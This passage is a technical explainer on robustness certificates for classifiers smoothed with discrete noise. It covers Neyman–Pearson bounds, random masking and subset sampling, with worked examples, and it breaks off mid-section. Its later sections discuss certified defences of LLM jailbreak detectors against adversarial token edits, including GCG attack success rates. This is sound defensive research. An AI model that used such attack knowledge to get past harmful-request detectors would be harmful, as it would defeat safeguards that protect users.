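# Robustness certificates for classifiers smoothed with finite discrete noise

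## Smoothed classifiers and the Neyman–Pearson bound on a finite set

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier returns the same label for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Researchers began to look for such proofs because small, deliberately chosen changes can make an otherwise accurate classifier fail. The change may be too faint to see in an image, or may be a single misspelled or substituted word in a text. Many defences were supported only by experiments, and stronger attacks later broke a good number of them. A certificate holds against every attack within the stated distance, including untried ones.

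Checking every possible change to an input is rarely feasible. A text of five words over a vocabulary of 50,000 has 249,995 neighbours that differ from it in one word and about 25 billion that differ in two. Methods that trace how a change spreads through a neural network, layer by layer, avoid this enumeration but are hard to apply to large models. Randomized smoothing instead alters the input at random many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each altered copy, and returns the most frequent label. When an attacker changes the input a little, the distribution of altered copies also changes only a little, which limits how much each label's share of the vote can change, regardless of the classifier's internal structure.

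Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method as a provable defence in 2019, using a bound from differential privacy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then gave the best possible bound for Gaussian noise on images. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) extended the argument to discrete data, where an attacker replaces a limited number of symbols. The argument reduces to one small optimisation problem, which can be solved on a finite set with a sorted list.

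### A vote over altered copies

The film review "a slow but moving film" is a sequence of n = 5 positions, each holding one symbol (here a word) from an alphabet of V symbols. Given an input, the smoothing distribution assigns a probability to every altered copy. Suppose it keeps two of the five words, chosen at random, and masks the other three, replacing each with a special symbol that carries no information. There are ten ways to choose two words from five, so ten copies are possible, each with probability 1/10.

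The base classifier labels each copy "positive" or "negative". Suppose it labels nine of them "positive" and mislabels the copy that shows only "slow" and "film" as "negative". The smoothed classifier returns the majority label, "positive". The clean probability p is the probability that the base classifier gives this label to an altered copy of the unattacked input, here 0.9.

The attacker may change up to r positions, where r is the budget. The Hamming distance, or L0 distance, between two sequences of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ, so a budget of r allows every sequence within Hamming distance r of the original. The certified radius is the largest budget for which the smoothed prediction provably stays the same. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, assume that the attacker knows the model, its parameters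 and the clean input, but not the random draws, which are fresh for every query.

A certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same within the certified radius, whether or not that prediction is correct. With a certified radius of 1, the review keeps its label if "moving" is replaced by "touching" or by "boring", even though most readers would want a different label after the second change.

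### The certification problem

Write P(z) for the probability of the altered copy z given the clean input, and Q(z) for its probability given the attacked input. Let h(z) be the probability that the base classifier gives the predicted label on copy z. For a deterministic classifier h(z) is 0 or 1, and for a randomized one it may lie anywhere between. The label's share of the vote is then

Σ h(z)·P(z) = p on the clean input, and Σ h(z)·Q(z) on the attacked input.

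The defender chose the smoothing distribution and therefore knows P and Q for any given attack. About h the defender knows only the single number p. A safe bound must therefore allow for the worst function that agrees with this number:

ρ(p) = the minimum of Σ h(z)·Q(z), over all h with 0 ≤ h(z) ≤ 1 and Σ h(z)·P(z) = p.

The real base classifier is one of the candidates, so the label's vote share on the attacked input is at least ρ(p). If ρ(p) exceeds one half, the label keeps its majority. The problem does not depend on the model's architecture, so the same certificate applies to a small network and to a commercial model behind an interface.

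Lee and colleagues state the problem in this form for general smoothing distributions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe it as a fractional knapsack problem. Each altered copy is an item with weight P(z) and value Q(z). The task is to fill a knapsack to weight exactly p with the lowest total value, where fractions of items are allowed.

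A greedy algorithm gives the solution. It groups copies with the same likelihood ratio P(z)/Q(z) into regions and sorts the regions from the highest ratio to the lowest. The ratio is the clean probability a copy adds per unit of probability under the attacked input. The algorithm sets h = 1 on each region in turn until the next region would take the total clean probability past p. On that region it sets h to the fraction that brings the total to exactly p, and it sets h = 0 on all later regions. Copies that the attacked input cannot produce have an infinite ratio, so they come first and add nothing to the attacked input's total. Copies that the clean input cannot produce have ratio zero and add no clean probability, so h = 0 on them.

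To see that no other function does better, let h* be the greedy solution and t the ratio of the region in which the filling stops. If t is infinite, the cost is zero and nothing can undercut it. Otherwise t is a positive number, because regions of ratio zero hold no clean probability and the filling ends before it gets to them. Take any rival h that satisfies the constraints and look at the sum

Σ (h(z) − h*(z)) · (Q(z) − P(z)/t).

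Where the ratio is above t, the second factor is negative. There h* equals 1, so the first factor is negative or zero, and the product is at least zero. Where the ratio is below t, the second factor is positive and h* equals 0, so again the product is at least zero. Where the ratio equals t, the second factor vanishes. The whole sum is therefore at least zero, and rearranging it gives

Σ h(z)·Q(z) − Σ h*(z)·Q(z) ≥ (1/t) · (Σ h(z)·P(z) − Σ h*(z)·P(z)) = (1/t)·(p − p) = 0.

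The rival costs at least as much as the greedy solution, which completes the proof.

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 for hypothesis testing. They considered a statistician who receives one sample, knows that it comes from one of two distributions, and wants the test that detects the second distribution most often for a fixed rate of false alarms. The best test compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. The lemma applies to smoothed classifiers because a base classifier whose vote falls sharply under attack in effect distinguishes altered copies of the clean input from altered copies of the attacked one. No function can do that better than the likelihood-ratio test, so the test's performance limits how much of the vote any base classifier can lose.

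### Three outcomes by hand

Suppose that only three altered copies exist, with the following probabilities.

| Copy | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Likelihood ratio | Cost per unit of clean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1/5 | 5 |

Let p = 0.8. The greedy rule first takes all of A, which has clean probability 0.6 and perturbed probability 0.2. It then takes two thirds of B, which adds 0.2 to each, so ρ(0.8) = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Taking all of A, all of C and a third of B also gives a clean probability of 0.8, but the perturbed probability is higher, at 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8.

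With p = 0.95, the rule takes all of A and B, which together have probability 0.9 on the clean input and 0.5 under attack. Half of C supplies the remaining 0.05 of clean probability and adds 0.25 under attack, so ρ(0.95) = 0.75. The bound reaches one half at p = 0.9, so any clean probability above 0.9 certifies the label against this attack. A modest gain in p raises the bound from 0.4 to 0.75 because, once the worst-case classifier has used all of A and B, each additional 0.01 of clean probability adds 0.05 to the bound.

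The review has even simpler regions. If the attacker replaces "moving", the attacked review cannot produce the four of the ten clean copies that show that word, so these four form a region with infinite ratio and clean probability 0.4. The other six hide the word and are equally likely under both inputs, so their ratio is 1. At p = 0.9, the greedy rule first takes the 0.4, which adds nothing to the bound, and then takes the remaining 0.5 from the second region, which adds 0.5. The bound is exactly 0.5, which is a tie, so the prediction is not certified. If the base classifier had called all ten copies positive, the bound would be 0.6 and the prediction would be certified against any change of one word. It would not be certified against two changed words, since only three of the ten copies hide both and the bound drops to 0.3.

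### Gaussian noise by the same rule

Cohen and colleagues worked with images, where the input x is a long list of real numbers. The attacker adds a vector s of length d (in the ordinary Euclidean sense), and the smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number. Densities take the place of probabilities. The likelihood ratio at a point z is

exp( (‖z − x − s‖² − ‖z − x‖²) / 2σ² ) = exp( (d² − 2·s·(z − x)) / 2σ² ).

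The quadratic terms in z have cancelled, so the ratio depends on z only through u = s·(z − x)/d, the displacement of z from x along the direction of the attack. The ratio falls as u grows, so filling from the highest ratio down means filling from the lowest u up. The filled set is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack.

Under the clean input u has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The filled set reaches probability p when the boundary stands at u = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Under the attacked input u has the same spread but mean d. The probability of the filled set is then

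ρ(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This bound exceeds one half when d < σΦ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64, and an attack of length 0.5 leaves the label at least 61% of the vote. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used the result to build a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that was correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49% of the test images they sampled. Their worst-case base classifier is linear and attains the bound, so nobody can certify a larger radius without further information about the base classifier.

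### What a finite set changes

Ties in the likelihood ratio are the most visible difference between Gaussian noise and noise on a finite set. Under Gaussian noise, the points that share one exact value of the ratio have total probability zero, so it doesn't matter how the rule treats them. On a finite set, a single region of points with the same ratio can hold most of the probability, as the six copies that hide "moving" do, so it matters what fraction of the last region the rule includes. A base classifier that outputs only yes or no cannot always achieve that fraction, so considering only such classifiers can improve the bound somewhat.

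The bound ρ is also piecewise linear, whereas the Gaussian bound is a smooth curve. Within a region, each unit of clean probability adds Q/P to ρ, so the slope of each segment is one divided by the region's likelihood ratio. The slopes increase from left to right because the rule takes the regions with the highest likelihood ratios first. In the three-copy example they are 1/3, 1 and 5, with corners at p = 0.6 and p = 0.9. The segments result from the small number of distinct ratios, which a continuous space can also have. Lee and colleagues show this with noise drawn uniformly from an interval of half-width γ around each coordinate. Clean and attacked copies then fill two overlapping boxes, the only ratios are infinity, one and zero, and the bound is p minus the clean probability outside the overlap. If the attack is measured by the sum of its absolute changes, the certified radius is γ(2p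 − 1), which is at most γ.

The two ends of the curve depend on which copies the clean and attacked inputs can both produce. If the clean input can produce copies that the attacked input cannot, ρ is zero until p exceeds the total probability of those copies. If the attacked input can produce copies that the clean input cannot, ρ(1) is below 1, so the class's probability can fall below 1 after the attack even if every clean copy votes for it. Both are true of the review. If both inputs can produce every copy, ρ rises strictly from 0 to 1, so each budget r has a single threshold, the value of p at which the bound equals one half. Lee and colleagues compute these thresholds in advance, then certify an input by looking up the largest r whose threshold lies below p.

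With finite discrete noise, the bound is computed by counting instead of integrating over half-spaces. There are usually too many altered copies to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and ten positions, noise that can put any token anywhere produces about 10⁴⁷ of them. But the greedy rule requires only two numbers for each region, its total probability under the clean input and under the attacked one. If all copies in a region are equally likely, each total is the number of copies times the probability of one copy. Once these totals are known, the remaining work grows with the number of regions rather than the number of copies. Most of the work in deriving a certificate for a new noise distribution is finding the regions and counting the copies in each.

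So far P and Q have belonged to one particular attacked input, but a certificate must hold for all inputs within the budget. For Gaussian noise, any shift of length d can be rotated into any other, so only the length matters. Sequences of symbols can't be rotated, but if the noise treats all positions and all symbols alike, the positions can be reordered and the symbols renamed. Lee and colleagues use this to turn any pair of inputs at Hamming distance r into a standard pair, in which one input is all zeros and the other is r ones followed by zeros. The bound then depends only on r, so one calculation per distance covers every attack. If the noise treats some words differently from others, the argument fails and the defender must look for the worst attack separately.

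### Estimating the clean probability

For the five-word review, ten runs of the base classifier determine p exactly. A 200-word text of which the smoothing keeps 20 words has more than 10²⁷ copies, so the defender has to estimate p from a random sample. If the estimate is too high, the certificate may be false.

A lower confidence limit solves the problem because ρ never decreases as p grows. The last step of the greedy proof used the equality of the two clean probabilities, but the conclusion still holds if the rival's clean probability is larger than that of h*. So if the true value of p is at least p₀, the attacked vote is at least ρ(p₀), and underestimating p can only weaken the certificate. Chen and colleagues give another short argument, in which they multiply the worst function for the true p everywhere by p₀/p. This gives a function that is permitted for p₀ and whose attacked vote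 is no higher than before.

Cohen and colleagues compute the lower limit on the clean probability p with a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k of N sampled copies receive the label, the limit is the value of p at which k or more copies would receive it with probability δ, the error rate that the defender accepts. For a unanimous sample, this condition is p^N = δ, so the limit is δ^(1/N). A unanimous sample of 1,000 copies therefore gives a limit of 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9931 at 99.9% confidence.

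The effect of this depends on the slope of ρ near p = 1. In the three-copy example, the last segment is steep, so a lower bound of 0.9931 on p certifies only 0.966, while knowing that p = 1 would certify 1. The loss is more serious under Gaussian noise, because the certified radius grows without limit as p approaches 1. A thousand unanimous samples cap the radius at 2.46σ, and a hundred thousand raise the cap only to about 3.8σ.

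If the defender picked the most frequent label and computed its limit from the same sample, the choice would favour labels that happened to do well in that sample. Cohen and colleagues therefore choose the label from a small first sample, 100 copies in their experiments, and compute the limit from a fresh sample of 100,000. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. For each input, it certifies a wrong radius with probability at most δ. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that without the correction for finite samples, a certificate is valid only as the number of samples tends to infinity.

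The certificate applies to the exact smoothed classifier, but in practice a defender has only a sampled version of it. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still push the vote close to one half, which will often make the sampled classifier abstain. In 2019, the classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images with 100 samples per prediction, and on 1% with 10,000.

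Smoothing also takes a lot of computation because of the sampling. To certify detectors of harmful requests, Chen and colleagues draw a million altered copies of each prompt and compute a separate one-sided 99% confidence limit for each prompt. When they recomputed the limits as if they had drawn 10,000 copies, the average certified radius fell from 1.64 to 1.39 changed tokens under random masking, and from 1.63 to 1.37 under random replacement. Zargarbashi and colleagues take 2,000 model runs per image as their reference and try to avoid most of them with a substitute test that needs less computation. On ImageNet at a Gaussian radius of 0.14, their version needs 51 runs and certifies 56% of images, compared with 70% for full sampling. It also gives a weaker kind of guarantee, because it bounds the rate of wrong approvals averaged over inputs, not for each input.

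### Majority or runner-up

Two rules use the bound to decide whether to certify a label. The simpler one certifies the label when ρ(p) > 1/2, because a label with more than half of the vote must have more than any other label.

With three or more labels this can be too strict, because a label can win with less than half of the vote. The second rule compares the top label's lowest possible share after the attack with the highest possible share of every other label. The upper bound follows from the lower bound. If a label has clean probability p₂, the event "any label but this one" has clean probability 1 − p₂ and probability at least ρ(1 − p₂) after the attack, so the label's probability can rise to at most 1 − ρ(1 − p₂).

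In the three-copy example, suppose the top label has probability p = 0.8 and four others have 0.05 each. The top label may drop to 0.4, so the majority rule gives no certificate. But each of the others can rise to at most 1 − ρ(0.95) = 0.25, so the top label still wins and the runner-up rule gives a certificate. Under Gaussian noise, the runner-up rule gives the radius (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), which is 1.24σ for the same probabilities, compared with 0.84σ from the majority rule. With only two labels, p₂ = 1 − p and the two rules are the same.

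The majority rule is the common choice in practice because the runner-up rule needs a reliable upper limit for every competing label as well as a lower limit for the top one. Lee and colleagues consider these upper limits hard to obtain when all the probabilities are estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues set p₂ = 1 − p. They had observed that votes not going to the top label tend to go to a single competitor, in which case this choice loses little.

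A detector with a yes-or-no output can use a threshold other than one half. Chen and colleagues count a harmful prompt as detected while the smoothed score is at least 0.000046, a value they calibrated on harmless prompts. Changing the threshold does not change the greedy bound, but it strongly affects the certified radii. In the masking and replacement configurations they re-examined, even a threshold of 0.1 reduced the average certified radius to zero.

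## Masking all but a random subset of positions

Masking is the easiest discrete noise to certify because a masked position reveals nothing about what an attacker put there. Suppose an attacker changes three words of a 100-word text, and each masked copy shows only ten words, chosen at random. About 73% of the copies then show none of the three changed words, so the attack does not change those copies. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) uses this fact to derive a certificate for images in which an attacker may change a limited number of pixels. The same formula applies to words.

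### Counting the copies that an attack leaves alone

The smoothing distribution picks k of the n positions uniformly at random, keeps the symbols there and masks the rest. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the k positions, so each choice has probability 1/C(n, k).

Let the attacked input differ from the clean one at exactly r positions. If the kept positions avoid all r of them, both inputs give the same copy. The k kept positions then come from the n − r unchanged ones, so there are C(n − r, k) such choices. Any other choice keeps at least one changed position, where the clean copy shows the original symbol. The attacked input cannot produce that copy, because at that position it can show only the attacker's symbol or the mask. The overlap, which is the probability that the attacked input could also have produced a given clean copy, is therefore

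overlap = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

The overlap is the j = 0 term of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If an urn holds n balls, r of them red, and someone draws k, the probability of drawing exactly j red balls is C(r, j)·C(n − r, k − j)/C(n, k). With n = 100, k = 10 and r = 3, a copy shows zero, one, two or three changed words with probabilities 0.7265, 0.2477, 0.0250 and 0.0007. The certificate uses only the first probability. A copy with one changed word among ten may well keep its label, but nothing known about the base classifier guarantees it, so the proof assumes that any copy showing a changed word could change its label.

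For calculation by hand, the same quantity is a product of r fractions:

overlap = (n − k)/n · (n − k − 1)/(n − 1) · … · (n − k − r + 1)/(n − r + 1).

The first fraction is the probability that the first changed position is masked, the second is the probability that the next one is masked given that the first is, and so on. In the example, the product is 90/100 · 89/99 · 88/98 = 0.7265.

### How far the vote can move

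Let Δ = 1 − overlap, the probability that a copy shows at least one changed position. Levine and Feizi prove, without using likelihood ratios, that a label's share of the vote moves by at most Δ. Their proof keeps the same random set of positions in both inputs. With probability 1 − Δ, the set misses every changed position, so the two copies are identical and the base classifier gives them the same label. Any difference between the two votes must therefore come from the remaining sets, which have total probability Δ. The label loses the full Δ only if the base classifier gave it for all of those sets before the attack and gives it for none of them afterwards. This is called a coupling argument because one random draw serves two distributions. The same argument gives a differential-privacy guarantee with Δ as its additive term.

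The proof is so short that one might expect the Neyman–Pearson bound to improve on it. *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) derives that bound using three regions.

| Copies in the region | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show an original symbol at a changed position | Δ | 0 | infinity |
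| Show no changed position | 1 − Δ | 1 − Δ | 1 |
| Show an attacker's symbol | 0 | Δ | 0 |

The greedy rule takes the first region at no cost. If p is at most Δ, the filling ends there and the bound is zero. Otherwise the rule takes the remaining p − Δ from the second region, where each unit of clean probability costs one unit of attacked probability. Hence

ρ(p) = max(0, p − Δ),

which is the coupling bound again. The greedy rule can beat a coupling only when the shared copies differ in price, and here they all have ratio 1. (Under uniform substitution the ratios do differ, and the greedy rule gains from it.)

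The overlap shrinks as r grows, so a certificate for r changes also covers every smaller attack.

Since ρ rises one for one with p, underestimating p lowers ρ by the same amount. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, the limit on p is 0.9931, which lowers the masking bound by only 0.0069 compared with p = 1.

### Majority and runner-up conditions

The majority rule certifies the label when p − Δ > 1/2. Even at p = 1, this requires an overlap above 1/2. The overlap for a single change is 1 − k/n, so a defender who keeps at least half of the positions cannot certify anything.

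For the runner-up rule, take a rival label with clean probability p₂. Its share after the attack is at most 1 − ρ(1 − p₂), which equals p₂ + Δ unless that exceeds 1. The top label stays ahead if p − Δ > p₂ + Δ, that is, if

p − p₂ > 2Δ.

The factor of two appears because a copy that the top label loses can go to its rival. A single base classifier can cause both the loss and the gain by returning the top label on every copy that shows an original symbol at a changed position, and the rival label on every copy that shows an attacker's symbol. Jia and colleagues use such a classifier to prove that no larger radius follows from the same information, once p is rounded to a value that a deterministic base classifier can produce.

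The runner-up rule improved results in their experiments. On ImageNet with five changed pixels, the share of test images both correctly classified and certified rose from 58.6% when they set p₂ = 1 − p to 60.8% when they estimated the rivals separately. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it rose from 61.0% to 63.6%.

### Masking each position independently

A defender can also mask each position with probability β, independently of the others. An altered copy is then shared exactly when all r changed positions are masked, so

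overlap = β^r and Δ = 1 − β^r.

Δ does not depend on n, because the unchanged positions do not affect it. Copies no longer have equal probability, since a copy with m masks has probability β^m·(1 − β)^(n − m). But a shared copy has the same number of masks whichever input produced it, so its ratio is still 1. The three regions and the bound max(0, p − Δ) therefore stay the same. Chen and colleagues obtain this bound from their knapsack formulation.

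With β = 1 − k/n, the two schemes keep the same number of positions on average, but independent masking has a slightly larger overlap once r is 2 or more. This is because, when the number of masks is fixed, each mask that falls on a changed position leaves fewer masks for the other changed positions. However, independent masking also makes the number of visible words vary between copies. For a 100-word text and β = 0.9, most copies show between 4 and 16 words, and the base classifier has to work on those with few words too.

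### A text of 100 words

The table compares k = 10 with β = 0.9 under the majority rule.

| Changed words r | Overlap, k = 10 | p must exceed | Overlap, β = 0.9 | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9000 | 0.6000 | 0.9000 | 0.6000 |
| 2 | 0.8091 | 0.6909 | 0.8100 | 0.6900 |
| 3 | 0.7265 | 0.7735 | 0.7290 | 0.7710 |
| 4 | 0.6516 | 0.8484 | 0.6561 | 0.8439 |
| 5 | 0.5838 | 0.9162 | 0.5905 | 0.9095 |
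| 6 | 0.5223 | 0.9777 | 0.5314 | 0.9686 |
| 7 | 0.4667 | impossible | 0.4783 | impossible |

To certify three changed words with k = 10, the base classifier must give the label on more than 77.35% of the ten-word copies. Seven changed words cannot be certified with any base classifier, because even if it gives the label on every clean copy, the proof guarantees the label only 46.7% of the vote after the attack.

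With several labels, the runner-up rule can certify some inputs that the majority test cannot. At r = 3 it requires a gap above 0.547. A label with 75% of the vote fails the majority test, but if no rival has more than 10%, the gap is at least 0.65 and the certificate holds. The rule does not help at r = 7, where the required gap would be more than 1.

Jia and colleagues also certify a weaker guarantee, that the label stays among the m most frequent ones. To push it out, an attacker must raise m rivals to its level, which means dividing the shifted vote share among them. If the m strongest rivals have a combined clean share S, their average share after the attack is at most (S + Δ)/m, so the label stays in the list if p − Δ > (S + Δ)/m. The full condition also takes smaller groups of rivals into account. At p = 1, the overlap must exceed 1/(m + 1) instead of 1/2, so for the 100-word text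 and m = 3 the largest certifiable attack grows from 6 words to 12. In their experiments with five changed pixels, certifying that the label stays in the top three rather than first raised the certified share from 60.8% to 69.2% on ImageNet and from 63.6% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10.

Even a perfect vote can certify a radius of at most about 0.69·n/k, because the overlap is close to (1 − r/n)^k, which falls to one half near that radius. Longer texts therefore allow a larger radius only if k stays small. For 1,000 words, the limit is 66 changed words with k = 10 and 6 with k = 100. Since a substitution does not change the length of the text, the defender can set k separately for each length without a new proof. The defender has to measure p to find out whether the base classifier can recognise the topic or sentiment from ten words out of a thousand.

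### Pixels instead of words

Levine and Feizi tested their certificate in 2019 on MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits each have n = 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels. They trained a small convolutional network on masked images and had it label 10,000 masked copies of each test image. So that the network could tell masked pixels from black ones, they encoded each visible pixel as two numbers, its brightness s and 1 − s, and each masked pixel as two zeros, which no visible pixel can have. Filling masked pixels with the average grey of the training images instead worked nearly as well, lowering the median certified radius by one pixel.

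The best reported setting keeps k = 45 pixels, less than 6% of the image. The smoothed classifier labelled 96.7% of the test images correctly, and the median certified radius was 8 pixels, counting misclassified images as having a radius below zero. Lee and colleagues had certified a median of 4 pixels using random replacement values instead of masks. At r = 8 the overlap is about 0.62, so the certificate requires p above about 0.88. For at least half of the test digits, the classifier therefore gave the right label in more than about 88% of random draws of 45 pixels. A unanimous vote (p = 1) would have certified 11 pixels, because the overlap must then exceed 0.5, and it falls from 0.520 at r = 11 to 0.489 at r = 12.

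The choice of k matters a lot. The accuracies and median radii in the table are from Levine and Feizi, and the last two columns follow from the overlap formula.

| Pixels kept k | Accuracy | Median certified radius | p needed for that radius | Largest radius at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 0.50 | 52 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 0.57 | 26 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 0.74 | 17 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 0.88 | 11 |
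| 70 | 98.2% | 6 | 0.93 | 7 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 0.92 | 5 |

With ten pixels retained, the overlap is so large that a unanimous vote would certify the prediction against changes to 52 pixels. However, the network can rarely recognise a digit from ten pixels, so p is barely above one half for the median image. Retaining more pixels at first raises p faster than it lowers the overlap, so the radius grows. Beyond k = 45, the network already labels most copies correctly, so additional pixels add little to p while the overlap keeps shrinking, and the radius falls. At k = 100, certifying a fifth changed pixel would require p above 0.995.

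CIFAR-10, where n = 1,024, showed the same pattern. As k rose from 25 to 75 to 150, the base classifier's accuracy on masked test images rose from 57.7% to 74.1% to 83.2%, while the median radius was 6, 7 and 4 pixels, respectively. At k = 150 even a perfect vote certifies only 4 pixels, so the median image had reached the limit. Smoothing reduced accuracy from 93.0% for the unprotected network to 78.3% at k = 75.

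On ImageNet, with images of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, the best median radius was 16 pixels, reached with k = 1,000 at an accuracy of 61%. That median mostly reflects how many of the 400 test images the classifier got wrong. Among correctly classified images, the median was 33, and the formula allows at most 34. The same median was 63 out of a possible 69 for k = 500, and 16 out of a possible 17 for k = 2,000. The classifier nearly always recognised these images from 1 to 4% of their pixels. Better accuracy could still have raised the overall median, but only a smaller k could have raised the radius much for images already classified correctly.

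Certified radii can be far smaller than the changes actual attacks need. Levine and Feizi attacked their MNIST classifier with a method that queries the model without access to its gradients. On a subset of 275 images, the median successful attack changed 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence. Even a unanimous vote could not have certified 31 pixels at k = 45. The certificate must allow for a base classifier that switches its label whenever one altered pixel is visible, and a network trained on thousands of random masks probably does not behave that way. However, the median from one attack is only an upper limit on the classifier's true robustness, because a better attack might need fewer pixels.

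### Certificates for text since 2025

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the proof requires that the base classifier's output depend only on the visible ones. Replacing the hidden tokens with a special mask symbol meets this condition, but models that never saw the symbol in training handle it badly, and deleting the hidden tokens shifts the positions of the others. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead blocks the model's attention to the hidden tokens, so that the visible ones keep their positions. It leaves the system prompt and the chat template unmasked, so n counts only the user's tokens, and the guarantee assumes that an attacker cannot alter the rest.

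A second model may also fill in the masked positions before the text goes to the base classifier. If its only input is the masked copy, it counts as part of the base classifier and the certificate is unaffected. *CluCERT* (2025) instead describes masking random words and replacing them with similar ones. When the substitute depends on the hidden word, the copy contains information about that word, and neither of the two overlap formulas applies.

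Chen and colleagues apply independent masking to detectors of harmful requests, built from language models released in 2023 and 2024. With β = 0.1, they report average certified radii of 1.00 changed tokens for Vicuna-7B, 1.82 for Llama-3-8B, 1.92 for Llama-2-7B and 2.00 for GPT-4o. Under a majority vote, all four would be zero, because a detector that receives 90% of the tokens has an overlap of 0.1 at r = 1, so even p = 1 guarantees only a tenth of the vote. The radii are positive only because the detector's threshold is 0.000046, which 0.1^r exceeds up to r = 4. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the radii to zero because certifying one changed token would then require p to be exactly 1, which no finite sample can establish.

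They also repeated each request up to five times within one prompt, which makes the harmful words more likely to reach the detector. For Llama-3-8B, the average radius rose from 1.82 to 3.88 at β = 0.1, where the limit is 4, and from 1.44 to 6.84 at β = 0.25, where the limit is 7. Repetition can bring p close to 1, but it cannot increase the overlap.

For ordinary short requests, the meaning of the text sets a tighter limit on r. Suppose that K tokens carry the harmful intent and that a copy with all K masked looks harmless. Chen and colleagues point out that such copies have probability β^K, so p is at most 1 − β^K. The masking bound is then at most β^r − β^K, which is positive only if r is smaller than K. By their annotation, K − 1 averages 2.12 on these prompts, so a better detector could add little to the 2.00 for GPT-4o.

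Cheng and colleagues report much larger radii for a fixed number of kept tokens, but their figures do not match the formula. Their theorem, as printed, certifies a label when p − p₂ > 1 − 2·overlap. Their proof ends with the correct condition, p − p₂ > 2·(1 − overlap), whose threshold is higher by 1. For example, keeping two words of the five-word review "a slow but moving film" gives ten possible masked copies. Suppose the base classifier labels six of them positive: the four that show "moving" and two others. The gap is 0.2 and the overlap for one change is 0.6, so the printed condition requires a gap above −0.2 and certifies the label. Yet an attacker who replaces "moving" with a word that the base classifier classifies as negative leaves "positive" with only two of the ten votes.

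If a fraction k/n of the tokens is kept and r tokens are changed, the overlap is at most (1 − k/n)^r. A majority certificate can therefore cover at most 6 changed tokens when 10% are kept, 3 at 20%, and none from 50% upward. Cheng and colleagues list median radii of 28 tokens at 10%, 24 at 20%, and 8 at 70%, the setting they recommend. None of these can be a valid certified radius. Their attack experiments do not depend on the theorem. In these experiments, the success rate of GCG, an automated search for adversarial token sequences, fell from 84.2% to 1.2% on a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on masked prompts.

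Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, tested a masking certificate in a more conventional setting, using RanMASK, a 2023 method that masks a fixed fraction of the tokens, as a baseline for classifying reviews, spam and unreliable news with RoBERTa, an older language model. Their own method instead deletes tokens, at a rate that rises with the length of the text so that the expected number of remaining tokens stays roughly constant. Compared with RanMASK and fixed-rate deletion, it increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average, while lowering accuracy by at most two percentage points. The certificates also cover different attacks. RanMASK's covers only substitutions, and an attacker who inserts one word at the start of a text shifts every later word, which can change the symbol at almost every position.

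## Random subsets when the attacker can add or remove elements

Inserting an element into an unordered collection, such as a training set or a cloud of points measured on an object's surface, does not shift the other elements as it would in a text. A defender can draw k elements at random, show only those to the base classifier, and certify the vote even if the attacker adds or removes elements. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) derived such a certificate for training sets, and *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) derived one for point clouds. The proof works by counting subsets, as it does for masking, but the attack may change the size of the collection.

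### Counting with two sizes

Let the clean collection have n elements and the attacked one n′, with m elements in common. Drawing k elements without replacement gives C(n, k) equally likely subsets of the clean collection and C(n′, k) of the attacked one. Only the C(m, k) subsets made up entirely of shared elements can come from both. The subsets therefore fall into three regions, depending on whether they can come from only the clean collection, only the attacked one, or both.

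| Subsets in the region | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a removed element | 1 − C(m, k)/C(n, k) | 0 | infinity |
| Contain only shared elements | C(m, k)/C(n, k) | C(m, k)/C(n′, k) | C(n′, k)/C(n, k) |
| Contain an added element | 0 | 1 − C(m, k)/C(n′, k) | 0 |

Under masking, the middle ratio was 1. Here each shared subset has probability 1/C(n, k) before the attack and 1/C(n′, k) after it, so the ratio is still the same for all shared subsets but depends on the two sizes. The greedy rule takes the first region at no cost and the rest of p from the shared subsets, where each unit of clean probability costs C(n, k)/C(n′, k). Hence

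ρ(p) = max(0, (p − 1 + C(m, k)/C(n, k)) · C(n, k)/C(n′, k)).

When n′ = n and m = n − r, this is the masking bound p − Δ.

### Three elements inserted, deleted or replaced

Take n = 100, k = 10 and p = 0.8, and let the attacker touch three elements.

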